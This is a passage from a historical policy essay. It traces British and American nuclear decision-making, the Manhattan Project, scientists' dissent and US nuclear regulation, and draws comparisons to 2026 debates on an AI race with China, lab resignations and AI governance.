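Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham, who sent it to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. Tizard thought a militarily significant weapon was very unlikely, but suggested a small committee to investigate. The committee, later code-named MAUD, first met on 10 April 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014).

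The MAUD Committee was made up of leading physicists and chaired by George Thomson. According to Fakley, in *The British Mission*, it commissioned research at four universities and at the chemical company ICI, and by the end of 1940 had found nothing to contradict the prediction that a bomb was possible. In its July 1941 report, the committee wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but now considered a uranium bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war (MAUD Committee, 1941). Officials passed the report up through a ministry, a scientific advisory committee and the chiefs of staff. Churchill had already decided to go ahead when the official recommendations arrived, because scientists and others had lobbied him unofficially.

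The British also sent their minutes and reports to Briggs, and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and visited Briggs. Oliphant later recalled learning that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then told the committee that it must concentrate on the bomb, and won the support of Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was in trouble back in Britain for speaking so frankly to the Americans, and he resigned from MAUD's technical committee.

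OSTI's *The MAUD Report (1941)* records that Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had received a draft of the British report through his London office in July, before Oliphant arrived. The story that Oliphant alone rescued an unread report is therefore somewhat oversimplified. Bush strengthened the Uranium Committee and asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the British findings. Oliphant probably hastened the American decision by persuading influential scientists, but Bush might well have reached it without him.

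Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission weapons might come to dominate warfare within a few years. Fakley describes its conclusions as very similar to MAUD's, though less optimistic about the bomb's power, the time needed and the cost.

Britain was at war and had more reason to hurry than the United States. Its officials also had a claim they could check, because Frisch and Peierls gave them a calculation instead of a general warning, and MAUD could pay for experiments to test it. In both countries, the decision depended a good deal on people who went around the official channels. The American channel was especially fragile because one uninterested official could block it.

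### How accurate the estimates were

The MAUD report appeared four years before the bombing of Hiroshima, so its forecasts can be compared with what happened. The outcome figures below come mainly from Ord.

| | MAUD's estimate, July 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | about 11 kg | about 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Energy released | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons |
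| Cost of the separation plant | $20 million (£5 million) | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | summer 1945 |

The MAUD committee got the physics largely right. It underestimated the Hiroshima explosion by a factor of about four, mostly because the Americans used more uranium than it expected. Its figures imply about 320 tons of TNT for each kilogram of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 250. The committee also gave a lower figure of 1,800 tons for the bomb's destructive effect, as distinct from its total energy. From any of these figures, a government could have concluded that one aircraft could wreck the centre of a city.

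MAUD's estimate was for a plant that would separate about one kilogram a day. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much, although by the end of the war they were producing slightly less, about 0.84 kilograms a day, or enough for one bomb every two months. Part of the extra cost came from building several kinds of plant at once in case some failed. But the gaseous diffusion plant alone, which used the method MAUD recommended, cost more than 20 times MAUD's figure.

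The committee made these errors even though it had consulted industry. The forecast that material would be ready by the end of 1943 came from ICI, which had talked to an engineer at a major electrical company. Physicists could work out the energy of a chain reaction from theory and small experiments, but nobody had separated uranium on an industrial scale. The committee also misjudged the alternatives. It set plutonium aside, partly because it thought production would take too many resources, and knew nothing of the work at Berkeley. Ord finds that the American uranium route eventually cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

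The low estimate may have helped the project survive. According to one member of the Uranium Committee, Oliphant told the Americans that the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain could not afford it. Nobody knows whether Roosevelt would have agreed as readily to a price of nearly $2 billion. The Academy's more pessimistic forecast did not deter him, which suggests that he would have tolerated at least some increase.

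Governments can reasonably trust specialists more on whether something is possible than on what it will cost or when it will be ready. One successful forecast is weak evidence for this, though, because historians pay most attention to the experts who turned out to be right. Tizard, Rutherford and Bohr were also experts, and all three doubted that much would come of atomic energy. MAUD's advice on how to proceed may be a better guide. The committee wanted to start planning a factory immediately, but said that no very large spending would be needed until engineers had tested a 20-stage model. A government that commits money in steps like this can act on a poor estimate and correct it as results come in.

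### Whether there was a race with Germany

Einstein, Frisch and Peierls all based their case on the danger that Germany would get the bomb first. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks at Cambridge, argued that the scientists who joined the American project were mistaken about this danger. The German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942. Officials and physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and industry needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

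On this view, the Allied project deterred nobody and mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Belfield doubts that Congress would have paid for such a project in peacetime. He thinks states might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. His other main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 they learned that it had four, while the United States had about 40.

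Belfield largely accepts that nobody in the Allied governments could have known what Germany had decided in June 1942, and says that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. That same month, the physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that Germany might be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence to support this. He assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans, and his fears also supported his own case for more resources. But Wellerstein thinks such fears were reasonable until 1942, because the two programmes had been in similar positions.

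The reply becomes weaker with time. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, and had told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, answered in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any doubt remained. American scientific intelligence officers following the Allied armies reached the same conclusion in November 1944. According to Ord, the United States did 51% of its spending on the bomb in 1944, so it spent most of the money after the British had reported that there was probably no race. Ord also finds it surprising that two governments so afraid of a German bomb spied so little on the German project.

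The mistaken cost estimates may have made the German threat harder to judge. Frisch and Peierls warned that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention, in which case failing to find one meant very little. Anyone who knew that a plant would cost hundreds of millions of dollars could infer much more from not finding one. The British conclusion of 1943 relied partly on the lack of any sign of industrial work on that scale.

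Groves was right that a German monopoly would have been terrible enough to justify insurance against a small risk, but his argument leaves out the harm that the Allied programme itself might do. For example, it helped to start the Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, at about the same time as the American scientists, and Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

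### Speeding up and steering

Britain and the United States became involved with nuclear technology very early, but mainly to get a bomb sooner. Einstein had asked for faster research, and the MAUD Committee wanted the work to have the highest priority. Steering the technology would have meant using that early start to influence who controlled the bomb, when anyone might use it, and how other countries responded.

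Frisch and Peierls thought civilian deaths might rule out British use of the bomb, and they proposed trained squads to measure radiation and keep people out of contaminated areas. Sixteen months later, the MAUD Committee counted the bomb's "large moral effect", meaning its effect on morale, among its main advantages.

Anyone who uses this case to argue for early government involvement in AI therefore has to say what the government would do. Funding faster development and setting conditions on it both count as early involvement, and one can undermine the other. Fear of a rival tends to favour speed, because every condition looks like a delay that the rival will not accept.

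### Claims of a race between the United States and China

Belfield worried that Americans would one day start a similar sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because they feared a Chinese project that might not exist. American officials now regularly describe a race with China. In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, from June 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is second and "trailing substantially".

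The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that American commissions and think tanks were calling for an AGI Manhattan Project, although China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. In March 2026 Kyle Chan argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies were competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve many industries. China's main AI policy, "AI+", is to add AI to fields such as manufacturing and science.

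Evidence from later in 2026 fits this picture less well. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

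The German comparison can mislead here. In 1942 only a state could pay for a bomb, so the German leadership's decision largely settled whether there was a race. AI companies can pursue AGI with their own money, so Xi's priorities do not settle what DeepSeek will build. However, Thompson describes China as well behind in computing power, and Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. On this evidence, some Chinese companies have joined the race from behind, and there is little sign of a state-led sprint.

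Chorzempa also says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on what American labs work out. If they are right, faster American progress would also speed up Chinese progress, much as British research helped the Soviet programme, and the American lead might grow by less than its advocates expect.

Thompson describes a common argument that the United States cannot slow AI development unless China does, and that China won't. Sheehan thinks this dilemma is real, but doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other. Some people who make this argument also benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the China race to argue for policies such as lighter regulation and military partnerships, though it acknowledges that some advocates are sincere.

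In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, and that it did not call for a slowdown. Later that month, Trump rejected global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent nevertheless said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

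Roosevelt could not ask the German government about its uranium research, and the German army kept its nuclear project secret, although German scientists still published some of their work. American officials today can talk to their Chinese counterparts and read what Chinese AI labs publish. They could still miss a secret project, but they would be much less justified than Compton was in assuming the worst without checking.

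## The Manhattan Project and who was allowed to decide, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project both developed and governed nuclear technology. From 1942 the American government owned the plants and the fissile material, kept almost everything about them secret, and left policy to a few officials. Some Americans now want a similar project for AI. The wartime record shows how officials made decisions about the bomb under this arrangement, and how well the arrangement protected the bomb's secrets.

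### Ownership, secrecy and scale

Private companies built and ran most of the plants, but only as contractors. DuPont operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and gave up its patent rights. No contractor could sell what the project made or decide how to use it.

Under General Groves's policy of compartmentalisation, workers learned only what their jobs required, and many did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Congress paid for the project through the War Department's budget, but only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

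In October 1941, Vannevar Bush brought Roosevelt the British findings and mentioned that British scientists were advising their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want scientists doing this in America, and kept policy to himself and five others: the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

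Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about what the bomb would do to the world after the war. He suggests the government could have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it, as it later did with the research institute RAND.

Secrecy also limited who could check the scientists' work. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. His colleagues calculated that this could not happen, and they were right, but nobody outside the project could review their figures. Ord doubts that an internal check was enough, and points to the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, which released three times the predicted energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form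 of lithium would contribute nothing. He thinks the wartime project should at least have had a second team work on the problem independently.

At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. Turnover was so high that about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. In 1944 it spent about 0.4% of US GDP. Four-fifths of the total cost went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium works at Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs.

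Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is more than 2% of US GDP, or five to six times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. The comparison is rough, because the companies do not spend all of this money on AI or in the United States. Still, their spending on AI in the United States would fall below the wartime share only if it were less than about a fifth of the total.

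How a project is funded affects how easily it can be stopped. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, rejects the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project mainly because private finance drives AI, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending.

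Public money also creates pressure to continue. In spring 1945 James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Roosevelt or Truman could have cancelled the project with little harm to the economy, but would then have had to explain the expense.

### Attempts to influence policy from inside

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and that reason grew weaker during 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left in December after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He later recalled that Groves had said over dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

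Histories of the project usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not persuade any of them.

Most of the organised dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished much of their work and had time to think about what would follow. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, had joined on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. In June 1945 he chaired a committee there that included Szilard. The Franck report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon. It recommended demonstrating the bomb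 on uninhabited land in front of international observers.

By then officials had largely made up their minds. In May Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb, and on 1 June it recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee then asked its scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel answered, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

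The Franck report was chiefly about relations between countries after the war. The panel considered whether a demonstration would end the war, so its reply did not settle the Franck committee's main point. The panel also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions, which left the longer-term issue to officials who had spent little time on it.

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman in the spring through Byrnes, who refused to pass on his memorandum. In July Szilard wrote a petition to Truman, and in an early draft he opposed any use of the bomb. In the final version, dated 17 July, he argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. He also asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed the petition.

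Secrecy made it hard to collect more signatures, because only people who knew what the project was for could consider the petition. At Oak Ridge, officers stopped it from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Teller took a copy to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not meddle in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves sent it to Stimson's office only in August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Ord says instead that Byrnes blocked it, but he may be confusing the petition with the spring memorandum. Groves later looked for evidence of wrongdoing to use against Szilard but found none. Many of the other signers could not get clearance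 for weapons work after the war.

The petition might not have changed Truman's mind even if it had reached him. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists in July found that 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in America, and 15% wanted whatever use would be most effective militarily. Most of them favoured giving Japan another chance before full use of the bomb, but the four scientists with official standing had advised otherwise. Access to officials was necessary to influence the decision but not sufficient. Ralph Bard, the navy's member of the Interim Committee, asked for a warning in late June and did not get one. Bohr had reached both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, with no more success.

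### Resignations from AI companies in 2026

AI researchers who object to their employers' plans can say so in public. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" in a post that drew 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

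David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, also resigned in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

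Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. Collingridge, too, recommended learning from mistakes only where each mistake does little damage.

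Coxon and Robinson had a freedom that Rotblat lacked, and they could also appeal to a government that was not building the technology itself. In 1945, the War Department built the bomb, advised the president on using it and controlled the channel for scientists' complaints.

Companies still keep a great deal secret, however. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment. Public resignations cannot replace such rules, because they depend on someone inside knowing about a problem and being willing to accept the consequences of speaking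 out.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further in *Bengio* (2026), urging people who put safety first to leave frontier companies because their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in people leaving, since he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory he founded.

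Benton says many of his former colleagues stay for the usual reason, which is the fear that less conscientious people would take their place. In the wartime case, Rotblat left and Szilard stayed, and neither changed the policy, so the record gives little support to either choice. But Rotblat left alone. Ord thinks that first-rate scientists were the project's scarcest resource, and that the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. If several such people had left together, they might have delayed the bomb.

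Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and agency. They did have influence over whether the bomb got built, but much less over what officials did with it afterwards. AI researchers may have a similar power to withhold their work, though perhaps not for long. Benton says frontier companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, and a company that succeeded would need its researchers less.

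Leaving together is also hard to organise. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists gave for continuing, and found them very similar to those of AI developers today. He thinks superintelligence will almost certainly be built if it is feasible.

### Soviet spying and the timing of safety research

The project kept information from its own scientists much more effectively than from the Soviet Union. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet source put the eventual total at 10,000 pages. Ord reports that Soviet recruiters rarely offered spies money and found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world.

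The documents helped Soviet physicists correct serious mistakes. They had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make, but in 1943 spies reported that natural uranium would work. Spies at Los Alamos later passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which used explosives to compress the metal. The Soviets also learned from official publications. The US government's account of the project, released in August 1945, mentioned that reactors can "poison" themselves by producing substances that absorb neutrons. The second edition left this out, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realized that the subject must be important.

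Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the wartime project between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI secrets leak at a similar rate, the leading group will have rivals close behind it and almost no time to spend on safety. Ord therefore concludes that researchers have to work on safety and control while they make AI more capable, rather than waiting until just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested.

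The Soviet case does not quite fit this argument, because the United States kept its lead for four years, at least twice as long as it kept most of its secrets. Soviet spies had a detailed design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants. Kurchatov estimated that captured German uranium alone saved it about a year.

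A rival who steals AI research might face a similar delay if it lacks the chips to use what it has learned. But a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that companies also want to make trained models, which are software, widely available for profit. DeepSeek needed only about four months to publish a model comparable to o1.

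Ord's range of leak times also has different implications for AI because AI moves so quickly. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks models can complete would grow by about half in two months and about a hundredfold in two years ($2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$). A two-month lead would therefore give the leader little advantage, while a two-year lead would be enormous and might allow a long pause for safety work.

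Another weakness, which Ord acknowledges, is that only the Soviet Union spied with much success. It already had an extensive spy network, many sympathisers in Western universities, and an alliance that blurred the line between sharing and stealing. Ord calls his view that spying will remain effective a guess, but one recent case supports it. According to a US indictment from March 2024, a Google engineer copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year before anyone noticed.

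The conclusion is stronger than the argument from espionage. Even a company with a secure lead might not know how large it was, or might prefer to use it to make money. Safety research could also take longer than any plausible lead. Some of this research has to wait until there are systems to test, but that is a reason to keep studying each generation of models as it appears. Benton complains that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in this work, which a lead of a few months would not fix.

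### Proposals for a second Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to the national laboratory at Oak Ridge. That November President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, in which he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

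The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its rhetoric. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post notes that the government owned the wartime project but now depends on technology companies, and calls America "a mere tenant". A commentary from CAFE, an American legal media company, criticises the order that created the mission for letting the government choose its corporate partners first and settle who owns the results later. DuPont's wartime contract, by contrast, gave ownership of the results to the government.

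A real AI Manhattan Project could merge competing American laboratories, much as British scientists joined the American bomb project, and so reduce the competition that Benton blames for weak safety work. It could also protect models better than companies do. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes a role for the army, partly because of the army's wartime experience in counterintelligence. But the article also says that AI development relies on known mathematics and model designs, which leaves fewer basic secrets to protect than in 1942.

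Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the comparison with nuclear technology is leading AI policy astray. But in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), she accepts that it highlights the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

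Gibbons thinks the comparison fails because the harm would come about differently. A nuclear weapon does damage when a government uses it, whereas an AI model does damage after a company releases it to the public and other people use it for things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Winning a race to build the model would not prevent this. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats, which is hard to reconcile with a programme dedicated to racing.

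A state AI project would move the decision to release a model from company heads to officials, who in a democracy ought to be easier to hold to account. Secrecy would make that harder. In 1945 most members of Congress could not question the plan to use the bomb because they did not know the bomb existed. An AI project could avoid this if Congress and independent scientists had a right to see its safety evidence, and if staff could take objections to someone outside the chain of command.

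## The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the regulation of nuclear power

Most members of Congress learned about the atomic bomb when the public did, in August 1945. Within a year they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which controlled who could own fissile material, who could build reactors and what information about them people could share. The regulatory system that grew out of this law is the model for several proposals about AI.

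### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The Truman administration's first proposal, the May–Johnson bill, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. The Army helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, worth about $150,000 today.

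Oppenheimer supported the bill, but many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought it threatened their whole field. Secrecy and official channels had kept Szilard's petition from reaching Truman in July, but now the scientists could campaign in public. The science writer Garisto describes how they debated the bill by telegram and telephone, and by the end of October scientists at the four main project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the bomb needed international control. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

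Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It would create a civilian commission, and it tried to separate basic scientific information, which anyone could publish, from related technical information, which the government could restrict. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists weak security, too small a role for the military, and civilian custody of the bombs among General Groves's objections to the bill.

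The scientists kept civilian control but lost most of what they wanted on secrecy. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that legislators found it hard to draw a line between basic and technical information. Early in 1946, they also learned that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. In April, the Senate committee added strict secrecy rules and a committee to represent the military, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

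### What the 1946 Act did

The Act transferred the Army's laboratories, plants and materials to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave the government ownership of all fissile material and barred private companies from developing nuclear power for themselves. The AEC also kept almost all of the country's nuclear bombs under Truman, and the armed forces took custody of most of them under Eisenhower.

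The Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it to generate power. Other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", so a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would hold a government secret as soon as they wrote it down. The government decides only whether to release it. According to Quist, the reasoning was that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while officials decided whether to classify it.

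Congress faced the problem of dual-use technology. Atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable, and Congress chose to restrict all three. The restrictions kept useful information from industry for eight years.

The Act's rules also applied to allies. Britain had merged its bomb project into the American one, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but few in Congress knew of the agreement. The Act ended most of this collaboration. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, which they tested in 1952. The Act may have delayed the British bomb, but it also strengthened the case for building one. Congress did not allow close cooperation on weapons again until 1958.

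### A commission that promoted and regulated

By 1954 the Cold War, which had helped to justify the government monopoly, had become a reason to end it, because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop nuclear power first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's own history, quotes an AEC commissioner who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The AEC continued to make weapons, and the Act also required it to promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

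Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would be safe, but it did not have to provide final technical data. Once the company had built the plant, the AEC checked it again before allowing it to load fuel. Outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed each application. The two-step process let construction begin while engineers were still answering safety questions, but a company might have spent a great deal of money before the AEC made its final decision.

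The first serious dispute came in 1956, over a plan to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The advisory committee found too little information to be confident that the reactor could operate there safely. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan, then approved construction by three to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued the permit, but said that waiting might delay an important programme. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, without releasing radiation outside the plant.

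After the Detroit decision, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required public hearings on reactors and made the advisory committee's reports public.

The AEC's two roles, promoting and regulating nuclear power, became harder to combine as the industry grew. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The new reactors were also much larger, and experts realised that the containment building might not hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested.

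In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not show that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had been diverting money from this kind of research to its favoured new reactor design, and it tried to keep the results even from the congressional committee that supervised it. When the results came out, the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts.

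By 1974 supporters of nuclear power wanted faster licensing and critics wanted a stricter regulator, and both thought the AEC should be split. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential inquiry in 1979 still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices of the NRC.

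### The Price–Anderson Act

Companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s partly because one accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but probably too little for a serious accident. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped.

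The Price–Anderson Act, passed that August, added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million and limited the industry's liability to the total. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident, and Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover.

The industry now provides the insurance cover itself. Since January 2024 the owner of each site has had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The original $560 million would be more than $6 billion in today's money. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

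After a serious accident, the scheme compensates victims without making them prove the operator was negligent, and it gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of the others. But the limit works as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than $60 billion in compensation for the 2011 disaster, about four times the American limit. Above that limit, American victims would depend on Congress to approve more money.

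### Whether regulation made nuclear power safe or stifled it

On one reading of this history, nuclear power became safe because companies had to prove their plants were safe before operating them. The best evidence for this reading is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which melted about half of a reactor's core but did not breach the containment building. Fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building, and it contaminated large areas.

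Strict regulation was also compatible with efficient operation. Longstreth and colleagues report that American plants ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000.

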